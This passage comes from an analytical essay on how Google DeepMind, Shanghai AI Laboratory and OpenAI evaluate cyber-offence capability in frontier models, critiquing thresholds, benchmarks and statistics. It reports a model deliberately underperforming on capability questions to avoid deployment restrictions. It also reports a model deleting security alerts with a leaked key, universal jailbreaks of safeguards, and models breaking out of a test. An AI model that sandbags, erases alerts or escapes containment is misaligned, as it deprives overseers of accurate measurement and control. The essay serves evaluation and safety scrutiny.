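The updated card of 9 May covers two versions. The March version solved 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard tasks. The May version solved 5 easy, 13 medium and 4 hard tasks. Google announced that the model had triggered the alert for Cyber Uplift Level 1 but had not reached the level. It said the alert meant that models might reach the level "in the foreseeable future", and promised more frequent tests and faster work on mitigations. Google repeated only part of the cyber evaluation for the May version.

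Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published in August, covers a variant that pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel. Deep Think solved 6 easy, 17 medium and 4 hard tasks. The number of hard tasks solved was unchanged, but there may still have been some progress, because Google had made a few tasks more realistic since the results in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on the model family, and older models did worse on the revised tasks. Google found that the alert still applied, but that Deep Think had not reached the critical level because it continued to struggle with the harder tasks, "which are representative of real-world scenarios".

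The same card shows that Google takes precautions when it can't rule out a capability. Deep Think had also triggered the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and Google said it needed more study to reach a verdict. Meanwhile, it treated the model as if it might have reached the critical level, and released it with extra mitigations and an internal safety case. Google did not treat the cyber alert this way because it considered the evidence sufficient to rule the capability out. OpenAI was more cautious about cyber, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" capability without proof that it did. Google reported deploying cyber mitigations for Deep Think too, but the card describes only the CBRN ones in detail, so readers cannot judge how well the cyber ones work.

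### Gemini 3 Pro and the harder set

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard tasks. On two of them, the model found an unintended shortcut. Experts read the records of those attempts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both tasks in the intended way, and counted both as solved.

| Model | Hard tasks solved | Alert threshold | Critical level | Google's stated reason or outlook |
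|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March and May 2025) | 4 of 12, both versions | Reached | Not reached | Models may reach the level in the foreseeable future |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | 4 of 12 | Reached | Not reached | Struggles with the harder tasks, which represent real situations |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 11 of 12 | Reached | Not reached | Solved none of 13 new tasks from start to finish |

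The rise from 4 to 11 probably exaggerates the improvement. The November report lists 6 hard tasks as solved by the Gemini 2.5 models, not 4, and its cybersecurity section does not explain the change. Better tools or more attempts could account for it. Google counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The Gemini 2.5 models had 50 attempts at each hard task, while the November tests used between 10 and 200, depending on the model and the task. A task that a model solves in 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of counting as solved after 10 attempts and a 98% chance after 200. Comparisons between models are therefore unreliable unless every model gets the same number of attempts.

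Google DeepMind had expected the old tasks to become too easy and had commissioned a harder set from the same outside developer. The old tasks each test one bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw, while the new ones each simulate a whole attack, in which the model might have to explore a network, exploit a flaw, map the systems behind it and exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 new tasks. Google DeepMind called these results preliminary but concluded that they "confirm" the model was below the critical level, and deemed it acceptable for release. Outside testers found that the model did some well-defined jobs faster than people but had more trouble with hard ones, which Google DeepMind considered consistent with its own results.

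Google DeepMind also used a cost model to interpret the scores. It had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, asking one or two experts per attack to estimate what each stage had cost and how much of it AI might automate. The March paper lacked this link between scores and attack costs. But the report's cybersecurity section gives no estimate of how much Gemini 3 Pro would save an attacker, so readers see only the task counts and the verdict.

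Later models have followed the same pattern, as far as their results are known. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) presented that model as Google's most advanced for complex tasks. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of company documents, records that the model was more capable at cyber tasks than its predecessor and triggered the alert, but did not reach the critical level. Google DeepMind has since announced Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. It can learn little about models of that generation from the old hard tasks, because Gemini 3 Pro solved all but one of them.

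### A better measurement or a moving threshold

There are good reasons to think that the new tasks measure the danger better. A high-impact attack requires linking many steps, and a model can be good at each step in isolation but fail to link them. The old hard set was also nearly saturated, so any evaluator would have had to replace it. Google DeepMind published the old score next to the new one, counted the two doubtful solutions, and kept the alert in force. The old benchmark determined whether a model triggered the alert, which Google had deliberately set well below the critical level. On this reading, Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold but then failed a more direct test of the ability that the alert was meant to warn about.

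The main reason to suspect a moving threshold is how Google had used the old tasks. In August it treated failure on the hard ones as evidence that Deep Think was below the critical level, because they represented real situations. Three months later a model solved nearly all of them, and Google DeepMind called a different set more realistic. Since failure had counted as evidence against the capability, this success should have counted as evidence for it, though not necessarily as decisive evidence. The report does not explain how much weight the result received.

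The definition of the critical level had also changed in September, between the two assessments. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have met the earlier criterion, a tenfold reduction in cost. The same report's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shows how much such a revision can matter. Deep Think had triggered that alert in August, but Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger it under the revised framework, even though it scored notably higher than Deep Think on one biology benchmark. Google DeepMind says the new framework is better calibrated to real-world harm, which may be true. The revision did not have the same effect on the cyber alert, which Gemini 3 Pro still triggered.

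According to Stelling and colleagues, disputes of this kind are hard to settle because outsiders cannot easily tell a justified adaptation from a weaker commitment when a developer revises its policy without recording the changes and the reasons for them. An explicit limit on risk would make the difference visible. To set one for the new tasks, Google would announce before the next test how many a model must solve for Google to treat it as having reached the critical level. Google instead has cybersecurity experts review the results and decide. Experts can notice that a model found a shortcut or nearly succeeded, which a fixed number would miss. However, no particular score commits Google to a conclusion, and the people who decide work for a company that wants to release the model.

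In addition, Cyber Uplift Level 1 concerns how much a model helps an attacker, not whether it can complete a whole attack alone. Google DeepMind expects "full or partial automation" of key skills to provide that help. In August, Google had acknowledged that an older suite of autonomous tasks could not rule out this level, because people might get significant help with stages that the suite left out. A similar objection applies to the zero on the new tasks, since a person can take over wherever the model gets stuck.

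An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an attack has four stages and a model succeeds at each in 30% of attempts. It completes the whole attack in 0.3⁴ = 0.8% of runs, or about once every 123 runs, so it has a 92% chance of failing every run in a 10-run test. Now suppose a person supervises the model, recognises when a stage has succeeded and repeats only the failed stages. Each stage then takes about 3.3 attempts on average, and the whole attack takes about 13 stage attempts. The same model would probably score zero on the test and still do most of the work for a moderately skilled attacker. The example assumes that failed attempts don't alert the defenders.

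There are also only 13 new tasks. Even if they were a random sample of realistic attacks, a score of zero would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a model that can complete up to 21% of such attacks. The report does not state how many stages Gemini 3 Pro finished before it failed, so readers cannot tell how close it came to completing any task.

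## Shanghai AI Laboratory's numeric limits on benchmark scores

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has published limits on benchmark scores that serve as an early warning, whereas Google DeepMind has not committed to any score that would count as reaching its critical level. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed 18 models from seven developers in July 2025 and proposed a limit on each of two cyber benchmarks. Every model stayed on the safe side of both limits, and the lab concluded that even the best performers had "no significant cyber offense risk". The lab published the scores with the limits, so readers can check how far the limits support this conclusion.

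### Yellow lines, red lines and the tests behind them

The lab sorts models into three zones. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and development or deployment of a model that crosses it should be suspended. A yellow line below it serves as an early warning, which makes it an indicator threshold like Google's alert. Models between the two lines need stronger mitigations and controlled deployment. Models in the green zone, below the yellow line, are suitable for routine deployment with continuous monitoring.

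The lab sets no numeric red line for cyberattacks. It describes the red line as the capacity to cause real-world destruction, and it considers current benchmarks too narrow and unrealistic to test for that. It wants simulations of critical infrastructure and a final judgement by security professionals. Yet the lab states in its abstract that no model crossed a red line. This is probably true of models that fail most hacking puzzles, but by the lab's own account its tests can't establish it.

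The lab separates uplift, where a model helps a human attacker, from autonomy, where the model carries out the attack itself. It tests for uplift with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four hacking competitions. Each model had one run per task, limited to 30 messages and three submitted answers. The lab imagines an attacker with some knowledge who uses the model to work faster, but no person takes part in the test, so it measures uplift only indirectly.

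For autonomy, the lab built its own benchmark, PACEbench. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, criticise ordinary CTFs for a "presumption of guilt", meaning that the model knows in advance that its target has a flaw. PACEbench adds fully patched machines that the model has to recognise as dead ends, and it puts some targets behind defences. The July 2025 version had 15 tasks:

- Nine tasks each involved one publicly known flaw in a web application. Between 28% and 86% of human practitioners had solved them.
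- Three tasks involved several machines, and in two of these some machines had no known flaw.
- One task required a chain of three exploits across two connected networks.
- Two tasks put a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests, in front of the target. One firewall was misconfigured and the other had up-to-date rules.

A model had up to five attempts at each task and passed if any attempt succeeded.

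### From a safety score to a number of solved tasks

The safety score on Cybench is 1 minus the share of tasks solved. The name is misleading because the score doesn't measure refusals or any other safeguard, and a model too weak to solve anything gets 1.0. Shanghai AI Lab set the limit at 0.6, so a model triggers the warning if it solves more than 40% of the tasks, or at least 17 of the 40.

The limit on PACEbench is 0.5, and the lab appears to use the same formula, so a model triggers the warning with a benchmark score above 50%. The benchmark reasonably gives defended targets more weight, so the limit doesn't correspond to any particular share of tasks. The single-flaw tasks make up 30% of the score, the multi-machine tasks 20%, the chain 20% and the firewalls 30%. If tasks within a group count equally, which fits the published scores, beating one firewall is worth 15 points and exploiting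 one known flaw about 3. A model could then solve all the single-flaw and multi-machine tasks, 12 of the 15, and score exactly 50% without triggering the warning, while another could trigger it with four tasks: the chain, both firewalls and any other.

| Model | Cybench tasks solved (of 40) | Cybench safety score (limit 0.6) | PACEbench score | PACEbench safety score (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
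| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 0.75 | 13.3% | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 9 | 0.78 | 41.7% | 0.58 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 0.78 | 38.3% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 9 | 0.78 | 31.7% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 0.80 | 26.7% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 7 | 0.83 | 10.0% | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0% | 1.00 |

The lab concluded that reasoning makes a model more dangerous, since turning it on raised the number of Cybench tasks Qwen3-32B solved from 2 to 7. But it also concluded that the risk has "a clear upper bound", because all models failed beyond a certain difficulty. Most of the Cybench tasks they solved had taken the fastest human team less than 11 minutes in the original competition. On PACEbench, no model completed the chain or got past the up-to-date firewall.

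The upper bound is less clear than the lab suggests. Two models solved a Cybench task that had taken the fastest team 42 minutes, and Qwen3-32B solved one that had taken 132 minutes, 12 times the supposed ceiling. The ceiling also partly reflects the test conditions, since a run counted as a failure once it reached 30 messages. This is an inability argument, so it depends on whether attackers need to be able to do the tasks that the models failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score implies that it exploited six of the nine known flaws, and someone attacking badly maintained websites may need little more than that.

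### Why 0.6 and not 0.5 or 0.7

The lab's only stated basis for the two limits is "our empirical evaluation results". It therefore chose them after seeing the scores, and it does not connect them to an amount of harm, a saving for attackers or a level of human skill.

The exact limit on Cybench made no difference in July 2025, because the best model solved only 10 tasks. A limit of 0.7 would have triggered the warning above 12 solved tasks, and a limit of 0.5 above 20. The limit made a large difference on PACEbench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have triggered the warning if the lab had used 0.6 there too. At 0.7, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 would also have triggered it. The finding that no model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks thus depends on allowing a higher benchmark score for autonomy than for uplift. There may be a good reason, since the benchmarks differ in difficulty and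 scoring, but the lab doesn't give one.

Chance also affects the score, because Cybench has only 40 tasks. If those tasks are a sample of all tasks of that kind, a model that solves 10 of them could have a true success rate of up to about 40% (at 95% confidence), which is the limit.

### Within the limits but not ruled out

The abstract says that no model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. The cyber section also concludes that all models were on the safe side of both limits, but adds that the lab is "not able to rule out" that frontier models have crossed the yellow lines. As a precaution, it advises developers to strengthen mitigations for models "approaching or exceeding" the limit.

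These statements are compatible because the lab defines yellow lines as concrete threat scenarios, so a benchmark score can only be a sign that a model makes such a scenario possible. There were good reasons to doubt that the scores were a reliable sign. The testers used the ordinary public versions of the closed models, whose safety training may have led them to refuse some tasks. The Cybench prompts did not include hints that a human partner could have supplied. The lab did not test malware writing or advanced social engineering. It also left out some of the strongest models of the time. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had reported in May as triggering the company's own cyber alert.

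On this reading, though, the limits are of little use for deciding whether a model needs mitigations before deployment. A model that triggers a warning needs them, but one that doesn't may need them too, especially if it is "approaching" the limit, and the lab doesn't define how close that is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one task away, since completing the chain or getting past the up-to-date firewall would have taken it above 50%. One more multi-machine task and one more known flaw together would also have been enough. The abstract nevertheless treats staying within the limits as enough to place a model in the green zone, where routine deployment is acceptable, which is inconsistent with saying that such a model may still need mitigations.

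The limits also had no direct effect on any release, because the lab was testing other organisations' models and could only recommend that their developers act. Thirteen of the 18 models were open-weight, so controlled deployment was no longer possible for them.

### A larger test and no stated limit

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the assessment using the enlarged PACEbench from the October 2025 paper. This version of the benchmark has 32 environments in four scenarios and uses different weights.

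| | July 2025 | Version 1.5, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single known flaws | 9 tasks, 30% of the score | 17 tasks, 20% |
| Several machines | 3 tasks, 20% | 7 tasks, 30% |
| Chained attacks | 1 task, 20% | 5 tasks, 30% |
| Firewalls | 2 tasks, 30% | 3 tasks, 20% |
| Highest score | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 41.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33.5% |
| Limit stated for autonomy | Safety score of 0.5 | None |

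Of the ten newer models tested, GPT-5.2 came second with 28.0%, followed by Qwen3-max (19.0%), Doubao Seed 1.8 (17.0%), GLM-4.7 (16.6%), Gemini 3 Pro (16.1%) and MiniMax-M2.1 (15.3%). Seed-OSS-36B, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 scored below 10%. Grok 4 solved only one of the 17 single-flaw tasks, which may reflect refusals or a poor fit with the testing tools more than a lack of ability.

Liu, Yu and colleagues barely change the verdict, concluding that the threat of high-level autonomous attacks remains low and that current risks are manageable. But their cyber section does not restate or revise the two limits, and the summary table no longer assigns each risk to a zone. If the old limit still applied, every model would be within it, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have a safety score of about 0.67.

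That comparison would be misleading, because a limit of 0.5 is much easier to stay within on the enlarged benchmark than it was in July. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's July score corresponds to solving six single-flaw tasks, one multi-machine task and the misconfigured firewall. Under the new weights, the same results would give 33.3% instead of 41.7%, before counting the effect of the harder tasks.

The published scores also conflict with the text on the most important point, whether any model got past a firewall. Liu and colleagues write in version 1.5 that none got past any of the three, all of which are current and widely used. In their score table, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 each score 0.333 in that scenario, which is one firewall out of three. The sentence may be left over from the October paper, in which no model got past a firewall. The cyber conclusions of version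 1.5 also describe experiments on seven models, the number in October, instead of ten.

If the table is right, this is a significant change. In October, Liu and colleagues wrote that success against any of these firewalls "would mark a critical leap in capability", because the model would have to discover a new way around the defence. Such a leap adds less than 7 points to the overall score. The stated formula also doesn't explain the scores for chained attacks. With five tasks that a model either solves or fails, the score can only be a multiple of 0.2, but the table contains 0.067 and 0.133. The testers must have given partial credit or used some other unstated rule.

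For uplift, version 1.5 only summarises the Cybench experiments and gives no scores for the new models, although the strongest models had most likely crossed the uplift limit by then. Irregular put the best Cybench score at 82% in November 2025, which would be a safety score of 0.18. More generous test conditions may explain some of the difference from the lab's 25% in July, but a model that solved only half as many tasks would still trigger the warning.

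### Whether fixed limits are worth having

The main advantage of numeric limits is that outsiders can recalculate the lab's verdict, try a different limit and find the contradictions above. They can't do this when Google's experts review results in private, or when OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable without proof that it is. A number set in advance should also make it harder for a developer to reinterpret an inconvenient result. The Shanghai limits haven't yet had this effect, because the lab set them after seeing the first results and didn't apply them to the next.

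The main disadvantage is that a limit on a benchmark score is tied to one test under particular conditions. The lab's limit specified the benchmark and the score, but not the number of attempts, the message limit or the tools, so a developer could stay within it by testing its model less thoroughly. Scores on Cybench also rose so fast that a limit well above the best score in July was less than half of the best published score four months later. Replacing an outdated test is sensible, but someone then has to decide which score on the new test is equivalent to the old limit, which requires the judgement the limit was meant to replace.

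A somewhat arbitrary number is more acceptable for raising a warning than for clearing a model. If 0.6 is too strict, a developer does some extra testing and adds safeguards it didn't need. If it is too lax and the developer treats a passing score as proof of safety, the developer releases a dangerous model without those safeguards. The limits would be more useful if developers always examined a model more closely when it crossed one, and never cleared a model just because it stayed within them. The lab could also let certain single results, such as getting past an up-to-date firewall, trigger the warning regardless of the total score. It would have to publish the test version, weights and computing budget with each limit, and if any of these changed, set a new limit before testing the next models.

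## GPT-5.3-Codex, treated as High without proof

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built mainly for programming, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, states that this is the first launch the company is treating as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model was that capable but could not rule this out. Google DeepMind had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern of results in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the older hard tasks and none of the new ones.

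### Two wordings of the High threshold

High is the lower of two capability thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open new ones. The policy commits OpenAI not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI can therefore release a High model once it has added safeguards and judged them good enough.

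In the system card, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up their operations. OpenAI names two ways a model could do this. But OpenAI's earlier post, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025), described the same threshold differently.

| Route | System card | December post |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | The model automates this for "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | The model develops working remote exploits for zero-days in well-defended systems |
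| Carrying out operations | The model automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | The model meaningfully assists complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems |

For exploits, the December wording is stricter, since many useful flaws are in poorly defended systems. For operations it is looser, because the model only has to assist people. OpenAI's system cards of November and mid-December 2025 already used the February wording, so OpenAI did not move from one definition to the other. The difference matters because all of OpenAI's tests run the model alone. They provide some evidence about automation, but very little about how much the model would help a skilled team, so OpenAI couldn't have used them to apply the second half of the December definition.

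### Three skills and a test for each

OpenAI analysed past attacks that had caused severe harm by either route and found that they all required the same three skills. It chose one test for each skill.

| Skill | Test | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering advanced exploits that are useful in real operations | Public CTFs of professional difficulty | Share solved at least once in 12 attempts (pass@12), based on 16 runs |
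| Automating an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range, with 15 scenarios in simulated networks | A scenario counts as passed if at least one of 16 trials succeeds |
| Working consistently, so that the attacker can scale up or avoid discovery | 34 tasks from CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications | Share of single attempts that succeed (pass@1), over 3 runs |

OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to test consistency, although the benchmark also involves finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's own experts consider these flaws fairly easy, so the company reasons that a capable model that still fails is unreliable. The model gets neither the application's source code nor a description of the flaw.

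OpenAI acknowledges that its CTFs and ranges have the usual gaps, including the lack of active defences, and that CVE-Bench covers only web applications. It therefore considers excellent results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

Under this rule, a model that misses the cut-off on any of the three tests lacks something that High requires, so OpenAI can rule High out. Passing all three doesn't establish that a model is High, so OpenAI uses a separate rule and applies the High safeguards in that uncertain case. OpenAI calls the cut-offs canary thresholds, its name for indicator thresholds.

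The claim that all three skills are necessary is weaker than it looks, because attackers can supply some of them. OpenAI would rule out High for a model that finds excellent exploits but misses the CVE-Bench cut-off, even if disciplined criminals could use those exploits.

### The cut-off that decided the case

OpenAI did not publish the cut-offs. The policy doesn't contain them either, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the revision, notes that the policy gives no details of the capability tests. Readers can still estimate the CVE-Bench cut-off from the results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) stated that GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous programming model, had missed it. That model scored 87%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and passed. If OpenAI did not change the cut-off, it lies above 87% and no higher than 90%.

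CVE-Bench is also the only test on which GPT-5.2-Codex is recorded as missing the cut-off. The two models performed equally well on the professional CTFs, so GPT-5.2-Codex would have met that cut-off too, assuming the cut-off hadn't changed. OpenAI did not report whether GPT-5.2-Codex met the cut-off for the ranges. The documented reason for judging GPT-5.2-Codex below High but being unable to rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex is therefore a gain of three percentage points on CVE-Bench.

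A gain of that size could easily be chance. Three runs of 34 tasks make 102 attempts, so 87% corresponds to 89 successes and 90% to 92. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points, larger than the gain itself. The gain would also matter little to an attacker, who could expect to break into 90 of 100 such applications instead of 87. The model still failed about one attempt in ten, and OpenAI had written in December that a consistent pattern of mistakes, "even occasional ones", is incompatible with the scaled operations that define High.

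This suggests that the December decision was too confident, because OpenAI ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex by a margin too small for the test to measure. It does not make the February decision wrong. A developer should rule out a capability only if the score is below the cut-off by more than the likely error.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex

The preceding models had improved much faster on OpenAI's tests. According to the December post, CTF scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI attributes much of the improvement to compaction, which lets a model keep working on a long task after filling its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. GPT-5 had also failed all four range scenarios for which OpenAI reported its results, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four.

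Irregular found no such improvement. In its tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26 of 41 challenges, while GPT-5 had solved 29. Irregular did not make full use of compaction, so its result may understate the newer model's ability. OpenAI still judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High because it missed the cut-offs on both the CTFs and CVE-Bench.

OpenAI's CTF figures are hard to compare across documents. The system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as level with GPT-5.2-Codex, but the launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), lists 77.6% for the new model and 67.4% for the old one without naming the metric. The difference may arise because the post counts single attempts and the card counts the best of 12. In that case, GPT-5.3-Codex solved about the same puzzles more reliably, which would be better evidence of consistency than the CVE-Bench result. However, 67.4% is lower than the 76% OpenAI had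 reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, even though it described GPT-5.2-Codex as its strongest model on these tasks. The figures probably come from different task sets or scoring rules.

### How much the range results depend on new scenarios

OpenAI calls the range results "a clear step up from prior models". It added four scenarios for this launch, so it helps to count passes on the old and new scenarios separately.

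| Scenarios passed | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 older scenarios | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 new scenarios | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All 15 | 9 (60%) | 8 (53%) | 12 (80%) |

GPT-5.3-Codex leads GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by three scenarios, two of which are new. Without those two, its lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9, or one scenario, and its lead over GPT-5.2-Codex shrinks from four scenarios to two.

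The older scenarios also differed slightly between models. In December, GPT-5.2-Codex passed one called Leaked Token by a route OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI then closed the route, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed the repaired version. (The text of the February card attributes the earlier pass to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its table and the December card both show it was GPT-5.2-Codex.) Without Leaked Token, the scores on the ten remaining older scenarios are 9, 7 and 10.

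Chance also affects these results, because a single success in 16 trials is enough for a pass. A model that succeeds in 5% of trials has a 56% chance of passing a scenario, so two such models would get different results about half the time. GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that its predecessor had passed. GPT-5.3-Codex passed, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed, the only three scenarios on which they differed. If the two models were equally good, there would be a one in four chance that the same model passed all three.

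What the model did in those three scenarios is more convincing than the count. In one of the two new scenarios, it had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out the flaw and exploit it. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the exact memory addresses they needed. In the other, it found a flaw by probing the service, although OpenAI had designed the scenario for a model that could look up the flaw online. The third scenario is older, and requires the attacker to keep control of a machine over unreliable connections. No previous model had passed it.

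Much of the lead comes from new scenarios, which also isn't suspicious in itself. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already passed 9 of the 11 older ones, so a better model could gain at most two there. But OpenAI enlarged the test without stating how many passes it required before or after, so outsiders can't check whether the requirement became easier or harder to meet. OpenAI also doesn't report how many of the 16 trials succeeded. It writes that GPT-5.3-Codex can "reliably" handle the unstable connections, but a published pass shows only that the model succeeded at least once.

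### Evidence that the model was below High

GPT-5.3-Codex failed Leaked Token and two of the new scenarios, one about hijacking network infrastructure and one about evading detection. Sixteen failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 17%, at 95% confidence. The fail on the evasion scenario is also debatable. In early attempts the model set off many alerts, then found a key that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model no longer succeeded, and OpenAI recorded a fail. Real networks contain such mistakes too, so the recorded result probably understates what the model could do. OpenAI had been more lenient with GPT-5.2-Codex, which still has a pass on Leaked Token despite using an unintended route.

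Irregular's tests are better evidence that the model was not High. For comparison, Irregular reran two models that OpenAI had not treated as High in cybersecurity.

| Average success rate | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

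GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category. Small differences in this table mean little, because the comparisons are rough. Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own programming tool and the other two models in Irregular's own software. In December, Irregular had also scored GPT-5.2-Codex at 79%, 80% and 49%, so that model's network score differed by 11 points between two rounds of testing.

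Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-stage attacks, and GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of them. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the model as "materially similar" to the two GPT-5.2 models. It reports that the model often made partial progress but consistently failed to reason coherently across stages or to adapt when an earlier assumption proved wrong. OpenAI reports nearly the opposite from its own ranges, writing that the model "sustains coherent progress through multi-step operations".

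Both descriptions may be accurate for the tests they are based on. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranges contain fewer distractions than a real network. This makes the right path easier to find, so a model has less need to recover from mistakes. Irregular's score of zero should therefore count for more than OpenAI's results in judging whether GPT-5.3-Codex could automate a whole operation against a reasonably hardened target. Going by these results, I think it's unlikely that it could, but the two sets of tests leave real doubt.

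### Why OpenAI still could not rule High out

A model can also qualify as High by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, and failing to complete long attacks is weak evidence that it can't do this. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex and used it to find previously unknown bugs in real software. OpenAI reports that the model was still producing new findings after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of analysis. CAISI's specialists took part, so this doesn't prove that the model can automate this work, but it makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

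Irregular's conclusions also fit the High definition better than its scores do. It found that the model notably helped moderately skilled operators and eased bottlenecks in vulnerability research when the task was clearly defined, though easing a bottleneck is less than removing it. Irregular said much the same of the GPT-5.2 models. It described the High label as a "conservative deployment posture" rather than a finding about the model.

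The failures were also hard to trust because they could have been intentional. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its capabilities in subjects such as biology and chemistry. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI reports no sign of this in the cyber tests.

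### The Safety Advisory Group and the safeguards

The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership. In November it recommended against classifying GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High. OpenAI reported at the time that the group also called for harder cyber tests, faster investment in safeguards, and a review of whether any routes beyond the two in the definition were worth evaluating. In December the group and the leadership decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to be classified as High. By then OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the threshold.

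For GPT-5.3-Codex, the group also had to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. It relied on an internal report, of which OpenAI published a summary, and found that they were. The safeguards work in several layers:

- OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful actions against other people's systems, such as stealing credentials.
- One automated classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model judges how dangerous they are.
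- OpenAI can send risky requests to the weaker GPT-5.2 instead, and can warn, restrict or ban an account.
- A programme called Trusted Access for Cyber lets people who verify their identity keep using the advanced capabilities for defensive work, such as authorised break-in tests.

Despite its name, trusted access gave logged-in users the High capabilities by default, and only those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. The model was available to paying ChatGPT users on the first day. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reported that OpenAI did delay API access, which would have let customers build the model into their own software and automate it at scale.

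The safeguards had known weaknesses. On deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught 78% of the dangerous prompts and 89% of the dangerous answers, but about three-quarters of the answers it flagged were harmless. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past a safeguard across many topics. They found six complete ones. AISI developed another in about 10 hours. That jailbreak obtained forbidden answers to 78% of a set of harmful requests, with up to 200 tries per request.

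OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable because jailbreaks are hard to find, account monitoring can still catch people who use them, and the company can fix those that become public. AISI's success in ten hours weakens the claim that jailbreaks are hard to find, at least for skilled attackers. The claim about monitoring is more plausible, since someone who sends the same harmful request 200 times is fairly easy to notice. OpenAI's case for release now depended on safeguards that testers had already broken, rather than on the model lacking dangerous cyber capabilities.

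### Safeguards against the model itself

OpenAI did not apply the same caution to the risk that the model would act against its operators. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the High label also required safeguards against a misaligned model, one that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but admitted that the policy's wording was "ambiguous". In the system card, OpenAI says it meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal independently over long periods.

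OpenAI also states that it has no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. It applied the safeguards for cyber capability because it lacked conclusive evidence, but it did not apply them for autonomy, where its tests were worse, because it had no evidence that the model had the ability. A company that follows a "cannot rule out" rule should explain why it applies the rule to one of these capabilities and not the other. OpenAI did monitor its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not adequately protect against such risks. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were questioning the same safeguards again, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face.

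### What precaution gains and what the label hides

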